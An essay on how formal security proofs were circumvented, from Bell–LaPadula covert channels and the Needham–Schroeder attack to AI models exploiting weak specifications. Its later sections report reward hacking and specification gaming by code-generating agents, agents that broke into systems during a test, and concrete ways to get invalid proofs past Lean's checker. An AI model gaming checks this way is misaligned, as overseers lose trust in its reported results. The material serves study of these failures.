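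Anderson and colleagues were less impressed by proofs about code, objecting that they may cover single modules without showing how the modules work together. They also criticised proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that the recipient's computer can check, for showing what code will do but not what it will not do. This criticism seems mistaken, because a typical proof of this kind shows that a program will not read or write memory outside the areas it is allowed to use.

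Their own method has a weakness in the tracing step, which relies partly on informal argument. They acknowledge that the result is not a proof in the absolute sense and say that it gives confidence through its "believability", citing an early version of the paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. But that paper described mathematicians who believed their own proofs. A subverter who has to explain why a piece of code is necessary will try to write an explanation that reviewers believe. The trap door can also be a subtle mistake in a check the kernel needs, rather than extra code, that makes the check accept one request it should refuse. Tracing would correctly show that the check belongs in the kernel, but reviewers would still have to notice the mistake.

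## Security proofs that adversaries went around

An attacker can get around a correct proof by exploiting behaviour that the specification does not mention, or by using knowledge or abilities that the attacker model leaves out. The attacker model is the explicit list of what the designers assume an adversary can know and do. Computer security has well-documented examples of both kinds of attack, because its researchers published their models and then argued about them.

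### Two rules for classified information

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted a mathematical definition of security that a security kernel could enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation wrote the one that became standard. Their model describes a computer as a sequence of states. Each state records which subjects (users and the programs running for them) currently have access to read or change which objects (mainly files). It also gives every subject and object a security level. The usual levels, from lowest to highest, are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret.

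The no-read-up rule lets a subject read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's. Armed forces already treated paper documents this way. Someone with a secret clearance may read secret, confidential and unclassified files, but not top-secret ones.

This rule was nearly enough for paper, because the forces trusted people with clearances not to copy secrets into unclassified documents. They could not trust programs in the same way. Suppose a general with a top-secret clearance uses a text editor that a spy wrote. The editor works well, but whenever the general opens a top-secret file, it also copies the text into an unclassified file that the spy reads later. This does not break the no-read-up rule, because the editor runs with the general's permissions and the spy opens only an unclassified file. The editor is a Trojan horse, a term that Daniel Edwards of the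 NSA introduced while serving on the Air Force's 1972 study panel.

Bell and LaPadula's solution was the *-property (pronounced "star property"), which requires every object a subject can change to have a level at least as high as every object it can read at the same time. While the editor has a top-secret file open, it cannot write to anything below top secret, so the copying fails. MacKenzie and Pottinger explain that checking every program for Trojan horses would have been daunting. The *-property was meant to make such checks unnecessary by restricting the editor however hostile its author was.

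The general can still write an unclassified memo, because each subject in the model has a current level, which may be lower than its clearance. The general can work at the unclassified level with no secret files open. The model's third condition is that every access must be listed in the access matrix, a table of who has permission to use what.

### Leaking through a file lock

The *-property stops the editor from writing to an unclassified file, but it doesn't stop the editor from signalling through the lock that many systems place on a file while a program reads it. The spy needs a second program, the accomplice, which runs at the unclassified level and is allowed to read and change an unclassified file, such as the lunch menu.

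1. The spy builds the same timetable into both programs, with ten time slots a second by the system clock.
2. To send a 1, the editor opens the menu for reading at the start of a slot and closes it at the end. To send a 0, it leaves the menu alone.
3. In the middle of each slot, the accomplice tries to write to the menu.
4. If the system refuses, the accomplice records a 1. If the write succeeds, it records a 0.

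In the standard code for text, the letter K is 01001011. To receive it, the accomplice tries to write eight times, and the system accepts the first attempt, refuses the second, accepts the next two, refuses the fifth, accepts the sixth and refuses the last two.

Every access in this exchange obeys both rules. The editor only reads a top-secret file and an unclassified file, and the accomplice uses only an unclassified file. A proof that the kernel enforces the rules is still correct, because the rules govern access to objects and the lock is not an object in the model. Designers had no reason to treat it as one, since they never intended it to hold information.

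Honest programs cause refused writes all the time, but these refusals reveal nothing useful because nobody has arranged for them to carry a message. This kind of gap therefore does almost no harm by accident, but it becomes dangerous when somebody writes both a program that sends messages through it and one that receives them.

Noise from other users only slows the channel down. If they have the menu open in one slot out of ten, they will sometimes turn a 0 into a 1, but never a 1 into a 0. The editor can therefore send each bit five times, and the accomplice can record a 0 if at least one of its five writes succeeds. If the interruptions are independent, the accomplice will misread about one 0 in 100,000. The repetition cuts the rate from ten bits a second to two.

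Computer security specialists call the lock a storage channel because it briefly stores a bit. In a timing channel, one program affects how long another waits. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of two programs that share a processor. The one with access to secrets keeps the processor busy until a chosen clock time, and the other learns that time by noting when it gets to run.

Butler Lampson of Xerox introduced the term "covert channel" into the open literature in 1973. He was writing about customers who did not want a computing service to leak their data. Defence researchers already knew of the problem, and Bell and LaPadula discussed it themselves.

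Designers can close particular channels. For instance, they could let the accomplice's write succeed at once and make the editor restart its read, so that nothing the editor does affects the accomplice. But then every legitimate top-secret program that reads a busy unclassified file has to keep restarting and may never finish. Disks, printers, memory and the processor create similar channels, because the purpose of time-sharing is to let programs share them. Designers can make each user's programs behave as if they had a separate copy of a resource, but in the 1970s this often slowed the system badly for legitimate users.

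Theory was of little help, because a 1976 analysis showed that no algorithm can decide, for every possible protection system, whether it is safe. This did not rule out solutions for particular systems, but the projects of the 1970s found that they could not remove every channel. The developers of a kernel for IBM's System/370 computers concluded that the best they could do was reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

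Whether a bandwidth is acceptable depends on what the attacker wants to send. At one bit a second, a 500-page report, at 2,000 characters a page and eight bits a character, would take about 93 days to send. A 56-bit encryption key, as used in the US government's standard cipher of the time, would take less than a minute. A bandwidth limit therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets, and a spy who can choose what to leak will prefer the key.

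### System Z

The file lock was outside the model. In the 1980s John McLean questioned whether the model was right about the things it did include.

Bell and LaPadula called a state secure if every current access obeyed the no-read-up rule, the *-property and the access matrix. They called a system secure if it reached only secure states. Their Basic Security Theorem shows how to prove this by induction. If a system starts in a secure state, and no step adds a forbidden access or keeps one that the step makes forbidden, then every later state is secure. Advocates cited the theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model.

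McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) showed that the theorem gives no reason to think the model defines security well. McLean reversed the *-property, so that a subject could write only to objects at or below its own level, and proved the same theorem for the reversed model. The reversed rule would let a program copy secrets into an unclassified file or, in McLean's example, into the *Washington Post*. The proof still works because the theorem is just that a condition always holds if it holds at the start and every step preserves it, whether or not the condition is a good definition of security.

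McLean's next example, System Z, satisfied Bell and LaPadula's original definition. He circulated it in an online security forum in June 1986 and published it in *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987). At each request, System Z lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the access matrix, and grants the access.

If an uncleared spy asks System Z for a top-secret war plan, the result is an unclassified user reading an unclassified file with permission. Nobody is reading up or writing down, so the new state meets the definition of secure. So does every state that follows, even though everyone can now read everything.

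A state records that the plan is unclassified, but not that it was top secret a moment earlier or why its label changed. McLean concluded that an adequate definition of security must restrict the steps between states as well as the states themselves. He proposed one in which a single step may change levels or grant access, but not both.

This rules out System Z. But McLean admitted that his own definition was too permissive, since it let a system lower a file's level whenever nobody was using the file. The spy could still get the plan by first having the system lower the plan's level and then opening it.

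Some defenders of the model replied that it had always included the tranquility principle, which forbids changing the security level of an object in use. McLean answered that the 1976 version, which he was criticising, did not mention this principle and that one of its example rules broke it.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, gave a fuller defence. He pointed out that the first volume of the model, from 1973, had included tranquility, and that anyone who objected to System Z could add it to the definition. His main argument was that the model was never presented as capturing everything people mean by security. He compared it to Newton's theory of gravitation, which explains the motion of the planets well but doesn't cover the forces inside an atom. The model covered three desirable properties, and designers had to decide what else they needed.

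Bell also objected to McLean's reasoning, arguing that if two definitions of security disagree about System Z, this shows only that they are different. Textbooks define the greatest common divisor in ways that disagree about whether −2 is a greatest common divisor of 4 and 6, and nobody concludes that one of the textbooks is inadequate. Bell said McLean had to rely on intuition to prefer one definition of security to the other.

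McLean was relying on intuition, but checking a definition against what people want always requires some informal comparison. A definition fails that check if it classifies a system as secure even when the system gives every secret to anyone who asks.

Bell's best example was a case in which relabelling everything is right. Forward observers carrying a computer on their backs are about to be captured, so the machine overwrites every sensitive file and then marks the blank files as unclassified. Bell imagined an analyst who finds this function in a design and asks the designer whether she intended it. The designer removes the function if it was a mistake, and otherwise explains why forward observers need it.

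This conversation is a form of validation, and it works well with an honest designer. But a hostile designer could give the same explanation.

Bell was right that a model can be useful without being complete, and System Z was a thought experiment, not an attack on a real system. But others expected more of the model than he did. The 1983 version of the Orange Book, which McLean quoted, described the *-property as sufficient to prevent Trojan horses from compromising information. System Z shows that this is false unless something also controls changes to the labels.

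The forward observers also illustrate a limitation that adding tranquility would not remove. The model records accesses and labels but not the contents of files, so when a system marks files as unclassified, the model represents blank files and war plans the same way.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had already published a different kind of definition in 1982. Their property, noninterference, concerns what people can learn from a system. A system whose users are divided into two groups, High and Low, satisfies noninterference if nothing High does affects anything Low can observe.

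To state this precisely, let w be any sequence of commands that users give to the system, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with all of High's commands removed. Write low(w, c) for the response a Low user gets to a command c after the sequence w. Noninterference requires that, for every w and every c,

low(w, c) = low(purge(w), c).

The file lock fails this test. Let w be the editor's single command to open the lunch menu, and let c be the accomplice's attempt to write to it. After w, the system refuses c. Purging w removes the editor's command, and the system then accepts c. The responses differ, so the design violates noninterference, even if nobody has thought of the lock as a place to store information.

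System Z also fails this definition. If the general writes "attack at dawn" in the plan and the spy then asks to read it, the spy sees those words. Without the general's command, the spy would see whatever was there before. Changing the labels makes no difference, because the definition does not refer to them.

The extra protection takes more work to verify. Under Bell and LaPadula's definition, an evaluator can check one state at a time, whereas noninterference requires comparing two whole runs of the system, one with High's commands and one without. In 1984 Goguen and Meseguer published a method for reducing this comparison to conditions on single steps, but someone still has to identify everything Low can observe, including error messages and free disk space, and prove that High's commands leave it unchanged. Low can tell if High fills a disk they both use, so each group needs its own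 share of the space.

Noninterference also forbids some things that people want, such as encrypting a top-secret message and sending it over an unclassified network. Low users cannot read the encrypted text, but it still counts as interference because they would not see it if High had sent nothing. The forward observers' computer has a similar problem, since Low can see the blank files appear. Designers therefore have to specify exceptions, and a mistake in an exception may let a secret out.

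Even without exceptions, the definition covers only the observations that the model includes. If the model omits the timing of responses, a High program can delay a Low program's responses to send it a message without violating noninterference.

The proofs for seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, have this limit, and its developers say so. In 2013 they extended the proofs to a form of noninterference, and they publish a list of what the proofs assume. For example, the hardware must behave as the model describes, the code that starts the machine must be correct, and devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be disabled or trustworthy. The developers also state that the proofs do not cover timing channels, which exist on ordinary processors. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. One program can push another's data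 out of the cache, and the second program can detect this because its next read takes longer. Anyone who uses seL4 to protect secrets can learn from these published limits that they need a separate defence against timing channels, though attackers can read them too.

### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

In the attack on Needham and Schroeder's 1978 protocol, Charlie impersonates Alice to Bob by forwarding messages between them. Researchers had analysed the protocol on the assumption that every participant was honest, so they had not considered an attacker who was a participant.

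The protocol lets Alice and Bob confirm each other's identity with the help of a server that supplies public keys. Anyone can use Bob's public key to encrypt a message, but only Bob can decrypt it. Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob each generate for a single run of the protocol.

| Message | From | To | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Server | Alice's name, Bob's name |
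| 2 | Server | Alice | Bob's public key and name, signed by the server |
| 3 | Alice | Bob | Na and Alice's name, encrypted for Bob |
| 4 | Bob | Server | Bob's name, Alice's name |
| 5 | Server | Bob | Alice's public key and name, signed by the server |
| 6 | Bob | Alice | Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice |
| 7 | Alice | Bob | Nb, encrypted for Bob |

Messages 1, 2, 4 and 5 only deliver the public keys. Messages 3, 6 and 7 are supposed to let Alice and Bob confirm each other's identity. When Alice gets Na back in message 6, she infers that Bob must have decrypted message 3, because nobody else could have read the number. When Bob gets Nb back in message 7, he infers that Alice must have decrypted message 6 for the same reason.

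*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) examined this reasoning with a method that became known as BAN logic, which tracks what each party is entitled to believe. The analyst translates the messages into logical statements, lists the parties' initial beliefs, and applies a small set of rules. Under one rule, if Bob believes that only he and Alice know a secret, and he receives a message that uses it, he may believe that the message came from Alice. Under another, if part of the message is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before this run, Bob may believe that Alice still holds the beliefs she expressed in the message.

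Bob starts out believing that Nb is fresh and that only he and Alice know it. When Nb comes back in message 7, the rules let him conclude that Alice sent it during this run and that she regards Na as a secret she shares with him. Alice reaches a similar conclusion about Nb from message 6.

The protocol was supposed to support these conclusions. Burrows and colleagues found only one weakness, in how the keys were delivered. Nothing in messages 2 and 5 shows that they are recent, so an attacker who has stolen an old secret key could replay the message that delivered the matching public key. Adding timestamps to these messages would solve the problem.

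They also stated that their method allowed for hostile intruders but that they made "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", where a principal is a party to the protocol.

### Lowe's attack and repair

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, also let the intruder be an ordinary user of the network, with whom other people might start sessions. The intruder could intercept messages, replay them and send new ones, but he could not guess a nonce or decrypt a message meant for someone else.

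Charlie is an intruder of this kind. His attack uses two runs of the protocol at once. Everyone already has the public keys they need.

| Run | Message | From | To | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Charlie | 3 | Alice | Charlie | Na and Alice's name, encrypted for Charlie |
| "Alice" and Bob | 3 | Charlie, posing as Alice | Bob | Na and Alice's name, encrypted for Bob |
| "Alice" and Bob | 6 | Bob | Alice, but Charlie intercepts it | Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice |
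| Alice and Charlie | 6 | Charlie | Alice | The same encrypted text, forwarded |
| Alice and Charlie | 7 | Alice | Charlie | Nb, encrypted for Charlie |
| "Alice" and Bob | 7 | Charlie, posing as Alice | Bob | Nb, encrypted for Bob |

Alice follows the protocol correctly throughout, since the message Charlie forwards contains Na, as she expects. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can use the two numbers to authenticate a request to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

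In the BAN analysis, Bob initially believes that only he and Alice know Nb. This belief is false during the attack, because Alice has given Nb to Charlie. Each step of the derivation follows from the one before, but the false belief leads Bob to conclude wrongly that Alice regards Na as a secret she shares with him, when she thinks she shares it with Charlie.

Even so, Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, called the published proof "incorrect", with some justification. A user would expect the protocol to keep Nb secret, but the analysis assumed this from the start. The translation into logic also added beliefs that the real messages do not express. In the logical version of message 7, Alice states that she and Bob share Na, but the real message contains only Nb. The derivation was valid, but that is a weaker defence here than for a proof that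 a kernel enforces the no-read-up rule, because this proof assumed much of what the protocol was supposed to guarantee.

Burrows and colleagues had come close to finding Lowe's attack. In the same work, they describe a flaw in X.509, a draft international standard for authentication. An intruder sends Bob an old message from Alice and receives a nonce in reply. The intruder then gets Alice to start a session with him, gives her Bob's nonce, and uses her signed response to convince Bob that the old message is new. They suggest including Bob's name in the final message to prevent this. Both the attack and the remedy are very similar to Lowe's.

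The X.509 derivation gave a clue to the problem because it cannot be completed unless Bob checks the time on the first message. Without that check, the rules do not let him conclude that the message is recent. The Needham–Schroeder derivation could be completed, however, because it assumed that Nb was secret.

Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to message 6, alongside Na and Nb, with all three encrypted for Alice. If Charlie forwards this message, Alice finds Bob's name where she expects Charlie's, and stops.

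Lowe used a model checker called FDR to look for other attacks. He described Alice, Bob and the intruder as processes, and specified what the intruder could do but not how he would attack. For the original protocol, FDR confirmed that Alice never completes a run with Bob unless Bob has taken part. But it also found a sequence of eight events after which Bob accepts a session that Alice never tried to start with him. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol.

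That search covered only a small system, in which Alice and Bob each took part in a single run. Lowe therefore proved by hand that if a system of any size could be attacked, the small one could be too. The result covers every strategy open to an intruder with the abilities he listed, including ones nobody has thought of. An attacker needs an ability that is not on the list to get around it.

One such ability is altering an encrypted message without being able to read it. Lowe had set aside attacks that depend on the method of encryption, but some methods make such alterations easy. With a stream cipher that has no check against tampering, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the corresponding bit of the message. If Bob's software encrypts the contents of message 6 this way, Charlie still cannot read the nonces, but he knows where Bob's name is. If the names take up the same space,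 he can flip the bits that turn "Bob" into "Charlie" and forward the result to Alice. She finds the name she expects and sends him Nb, as she did before the repair.

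## How AI code generators treat weak specifications

Charlie and the other attackers in these cases knew what each system was for and looked for a way around it. An AI model that writes a program to meet a formal specification may have no information about the program's purpose beyond that specification. If it returns a useless program that meets the specification, it may have exploited a hole or simply done what it was asked.

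### Programs written to someone else's specification

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as having a language model write a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 7,141 in the proof assistant Lean. They came from earlier verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of them from one formal language to another.

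In the main experiments, a model received the specification without any description in ordinary language. For most tasks, it had five attempts and saw the error messages between them, and it could change the program to make the proof easier. The share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A script checked for known ways of cheating, such as telling the verifier to assume what it should prove, or replacing the postcondition with "true".

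Bursuc and his co-authors then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, at most 125 programs in all. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were bad translations, so about a quarter of these proofs established something other than what the task's original author intended. The programs may still have been correct, just as a program that really sorts is correct even if its specification only requires the output to be in order. The sample took equal numbers from small and large sources, so these are not rates for the whole collection.

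When Dafny specifications were weak, the models gave trivial solutions. Bursuc and colleagues called this correct behaviour, arguing that a weak specification still defines a valid task, though not the intended one. They considered it cheating for a model to rewrite the postcondition, but not to exploit a weak one.

Models differed in whether they did better on tasks with weak specifications. The benchmark reports 4,006 of the Lean tasks separately because their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of these and 18% of the other Lean tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 6% and 11%, respectively. The weakly specified tasks often require several functions that work together, and this added difficulty may have outweighed the weaker requirements. They came with unit tests that might have exposed trivial solutions, but the experiments did not use them.

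### Training a model to pass

The models in that benchmark had not trained on its tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis by Max Tan, describes training a small model on them. Tan rewarded the model for Dafny programs that verified and gave partial credit for programs that only compiled. The model's average score on tasks held back from training rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

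Tan found that, as training went on, the model's answers to five of the held-back tasks became short and repetitive. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0. In another task about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program simply called it.

Tan classes both answers as "specification hacking", but only the first lies in the specification gap. The farm program returns the right area, so it would satisfy anyone who wanted the area, though it is poor evidence that the model can work out an algorithm.

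Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise in the score came from weak specifications. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of them. That left 196 of the 677 tasks from the source used for the first run. A new run on the filtered tasks peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. This is consistent with weak specifications having inflated the first score, but the filter also removed easy tasks, so the score would probably have fallen anyway. Training still helped a larger model on the better specifications, raising the share of tasks it verified within four attempts from 5.4% to 31.1%.

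### Specifications that models write

The weak specifications in these experiments came from people or from faulty translation, but a model can also write a weak specification itself. *Verus-SpecGym* tests how well AI agents write specifications, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. An agent reads a problem in ordinary language and writes a precondition and a postcondition for it in Verus. The evaluator then checks whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, and whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Many of the test cases come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's programs after those had passed the official tests.

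Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-source models did so for 21.5% to 25.5%, and many of their specifications did not compile.

In one problem, a program must split a range of whole numbers into pairs whose two numbers are coprime, meaning that they share no factor except 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition requiring only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepts the pair (3, 6), although both are divisible by 3. In another problem, the program must choose four sticks from a list to form a rectangle as close to a square as possible. The same model's specification requires only that the sticks form a rectangle. If the sticks include two each of lengths 1, 2 and 8, the right answer is the 1 × 2 rectangle, but the specification also accepts 1 × 8.

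The error in the rectangle specification seems the more dangerous of the two. The natural solution to the first problem pairs each number with the next, and consecutive numbers are always coprime, so a generator is unlikely to write a wrong program that the weak specification accepts. In the rectangle problem, returning the first rectangle found is easier than comparing them all, and easier to prove correct under the weak specification.

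A precondition that is too strict also leaves out inputs the program may receive, as it did with long lists in the sorting example. In the paper's example of a search through a sorted list, the precondition requires every number to be strictly larger than the one before, which excludes lists with repeated numbers. A precondition that is too loose is less harmful, since it only requires the program to handle inputs it will never receive.

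The models had usually understood the problems. The evaluators could check GPT-5.3-Codex's ordinary programming on 187 of the problems for which it wrote a wrong specification, and it solved 153 of them in Python. Its errors also varied between runs. It succeeded on 56% to 58% of the problems in each of three runs, but on only 35% in all three. If the runs had been completely independent, it would have succeeded on about 18% in all three, so the failures were partly random and partly due to recurring difficulties. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were wrong.

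Nothing suggests that the agents left these holes deliberately. While working, they could test a draft only against three examples of valid behaviour, so a specification that accepted everything would have passed. But their instructions stated that the final evaluation would also include behaviour the specification should reject, so they had little to gain from writing a permissive one.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, found much less evidence of weakness. Six models wrote specifications in the proof assistant Rocq for 164 short exercises, working from both a description and a correct program. One of the six, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then tried to prove that each specification, including its own, accepted the right outputs, which averaged about 756 per exercise. The success rate ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1's specifications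 to 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview's, and the main obstacle was invalid syntax. In total, 107 specifications accepted every right output, and the evaluation found none of these accepting a wrong one.

That evaluation was rather lenient, however. It used ten wrong outputs per exercise, generated by making small automatic changes to a correct program, whereas *Verus-SpecGym* used an average of 55 per problem, mainly from competitors' real mistakes. Gemini also tried to prove that a specification accepted a wrong output only if it already suspected so. The 107 specifications that passed were probably for easy exercises, since even specifications written by human experts passed only 30% of the time, largely because the proofs were too hard for the model.

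### Specifications written from faulty code

A company may already have a program and want a model to write a specification for it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 1,403 C programs submitted to programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models, with extended reasoning turned off, received the problem and a program and wrote a specification for the verifier Frama-C. They were not told whether the program was correct.

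A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification. A bad specification can let it pass, either because it is too weak to exclude the fault or because it is "misled", meaning that it describes what the faulty program does. For example, suppose the request is for enough buses for every pupil, but the division program returns the number of buses the pupils fill completely. A misled specification would give that number as the correct result.

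| Model | Faulty programs that got a faithful specification | Passed with a misled specification | Passed with a weak specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 of 903 (26%) | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 of 903 (25%) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 of 903 (24%) | 36 | 33 |

The remaining specifications were mostly invalid, wrong in other ways or too complicated to classify. GPT-5.5 wrote 303 of the unclassified ones, so its true rate of faithful specifications may be higher than measured. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications by running tests, and these classifications agreed only moderately with human readers' judgements.

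Faulty programs passed in 6.8% of cases. Correct programs passed in only 18.5%, because the models often wrote specifications that Frama-C could not parse or prove. If half of a company's programs were faulty, about 27% of those that passed would be faulty, or about 13% if it used only GPT-5.5. A proof against a specification that a model wrote from the code is therefore fairly weak evidence that the program is correct.

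Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for every model. This is the loss of independence that De Millo and his co-authors warned about. When Wang and colleagues had the models work out the requirements separately first, letting them then revise their specifications raised the overall share of faithful ones from 25% to 29%. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without it, and its rate of faithful specifications fell after the first round of repairs.

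GPT-5.5 could often detect the faults when it instead traced each program's behaviour in ordinary language and then judged whether the program met the requirement. In a comparison on 557 of the programs, it approved 87.5% of the correct ones and only 6.4% of the faulty ones this way. Competitors had made these faults by accident. A programmer who expected a model to write the specification could choose names and comments that made a fault look intended, and would probably mislead the model more often.

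### Shortcuts in definitions

Even when people specify the theorem that an agent must prove, the agent may control some of the definitions the theorem uses. Suppose an agent has to prove in Lean that a program returns enough buses, but can choose the definition of "enough". If the agent defines it as "at least zero", a valid proof takes only one line.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a case of this from another group's work. In a 2026 research swarm of AI agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on, which exposes a proof that assumes its conclusion. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a shortcut in a definition does not appear in that list, because it changes what the theorem means.

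It is unclear from the figure of 34 whether the agents were looking for shortcuts. A programmer may write a dummy definition to get the rest of a file working and forget to replace it. Definitions can also go wrong by accident. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a formal proof in the theory of gases that included a statement about a class of functions, but the class was defined so that it contained only the function that is always zero. This made the statement trivially true. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer later noticed the error.

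### Plain reading or exploitation

A human programmer given only the contract for Cowbell Packing would probably ask what the program was for. If nobody could answer, returning 0 would be a reasonable reading of the task. The trivial answers in the vericoding benchmark can be defended in the same way, since the models had no description and nobody to ask.

These answers nevertheless appear exactly where the specification is weak. If the contract had described the packing, the answer 0 would have failed. A model's good record on strong specifications is therefore little evidence of what it will do with a weak one. In this respect the trivial answers resemble the lazy programmer's code, which counts as adversarial error. Tan's trained model is a clearer case, because training reinforced whatever passed.

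Intent still matters when choosing a remedy. If a model gives a trivial answer because it doesn't know the program's purpose, describing the purpose should help. Bursuc and colleagues came close to testing this by adding ordinary-language descriptions to one group of tasks. Of the Dafny tasks in that group, 87.3% were solved by at least one model without descriptions and 86.6% with them. But they compared only how often the programs verified, so a model that replaced a trivial program with a useful one would have scored the same.

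Tests with impossible tasks come closer to separating the two explanations. Each visible test file in ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems by Zhong and colleagues, contains a deliberate error, so every correct solution fails one test. In the bus example, the file might say that 100 pupils need four buses with 40 seats each. A program can pass only by giving a wrong answer, for instance with a special line that returns 4 for exactly those inputs, which nobody would write from a plain reading of the problem.

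*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses these problems in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Under the instructions, an agent that cannot complete the task as specified should write "ABORT" and explain why. Without that option, writing the special line could be defended as obedience to the tests, but an agent that has the option and still writes the line has put passing the tests ahead of the stated problem.

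Agents can also take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as near-copies of training examples in the test data. Overall, 57.1% of judgements classed the agent's final solution as reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended work. The rate was 82.5% for one type of task and 16.3% for another. Adding a rule about valid methods to the instructions reduced the overall rate by only about 6 percentage points, and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, took shortcuts more often with the rule than without it. The main problem for these agents was evidently not a lack of information about which methods were valid.

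In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported on agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security test, apparently mainly to learn how they would be scored. Some designers of coding benchmarks now plan for hostile behaviour. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) treats the agents' code as "potentially adversarial". It denies that code permission to read the expected outputs, and in some tasks it alters public tests so that memorised answers fail.

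This evidence comes from tests and scores, and it may not carry over fully to formal specifications. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply the annotations that the verifier VeriFast needs to prove 303 C functions correct. A model could have made the proof easier by changing the function or weakening its contract. Only 31.4% of the results verified, yet the models kept the intended behaviour in 91% of the code and 92% of the preconditions and postconditions. But Fan and colleagues gave a model each program and recorded what it produced, so there was little pressure to find an easier contract. A company that reran the model until something verified, and let it edit the contract each time, would be selecting for easier contracts.

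## How AI provers exploit flaws in proof checking

A company that stops a model from editing the contract still depends on the program that checks the proof. Many AI provers write their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant designed for people who want valid proofs and so gain nothing by fooling the checker. But a model whose training rewards accepted proofs gets the same reward for an invalid proof that Lean accepts as for a valid one.

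Lean's reference manual now treats these two kinds of author differently. In everyday use, looking for a pair of blue check marks beside a theorem is enough. An earlier version of the manual explained that honest use allows for mistakes and bugs, but not for code that clearly serves only to get around the system. The manual calls such code "malicious" and includes "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in that category. This is close to defining adversarial error by selection, since a model's output needs the stronger check whether or not the model intends anything.

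### From source file to proof kernel

Suppose an agent has to prove in Lean that a program returns enough buses. Its work goes through four stages:

1. The agent writes a source file with definitions, the theorem's statement and a proof. The proof consists mainly of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this equation" or "argue by induction".
2. Lean runs the tactics and turns them into a proof term, which spells out every logical step. Authors can add their own tactics and notation, and these are programs that Lean also runs at this stage.
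3. The proof kernel checks that the proof term establishes the statement. If it does, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the record of definitions and theorems that later proofs may use.
4. Lean reports errors and warnings. A grading program reads the report and decides whether the agent succeeded.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that only the kernel provides mathematical certainty, and only about the formal statement it receives. A file can pass all four stages without proving the intended theorem in at least five ways:

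- The proof contains a placeholder. Lean's "sorry" command stands in for a missing proof, so that a mathematician can write the rest of an argument and fill the gap later. Lean normally prints a warning, but the file still compiles.
- The author alters the statement, either directly or by redefining a word that it uses.
- The author adds an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and derives the theorem from it.
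- The proof extends trust to the compiler. For a long calculation, an author can have Lean compile and run a program and accept the answer, instead of having the kernel check each step. A compiler bug can then make a false theorem pass, and an attack like Thompson's would be the extreme case.
- The author's own code interferes while Lean compiles the file. It might put a theorem into the environment without sending it to the kernel, or tamper with the final report.

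Lean's developers knew about the last danger before AI provers were common. One of them, Sebastian Ullrich, wrote on the Lean community (2023) forum that running users' programs in the same process as the system was "inherently problematic for absolute soundness". Honest users accepted the risk because they wanted custom tactics and did not want to deceive themselves.

### What provers have done

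DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model released in 2025, benefited from a bug in a tactic that searches Lean's library for a useful theorem. Under certain conditions the tactic left a placeholder in the proof, and a second bug suppressed the usual warning. Lean then reported success even though the theorem had never passed the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such proofs among those claimed for the model, one on the miniF2F benchmark and two on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug in the tactic.

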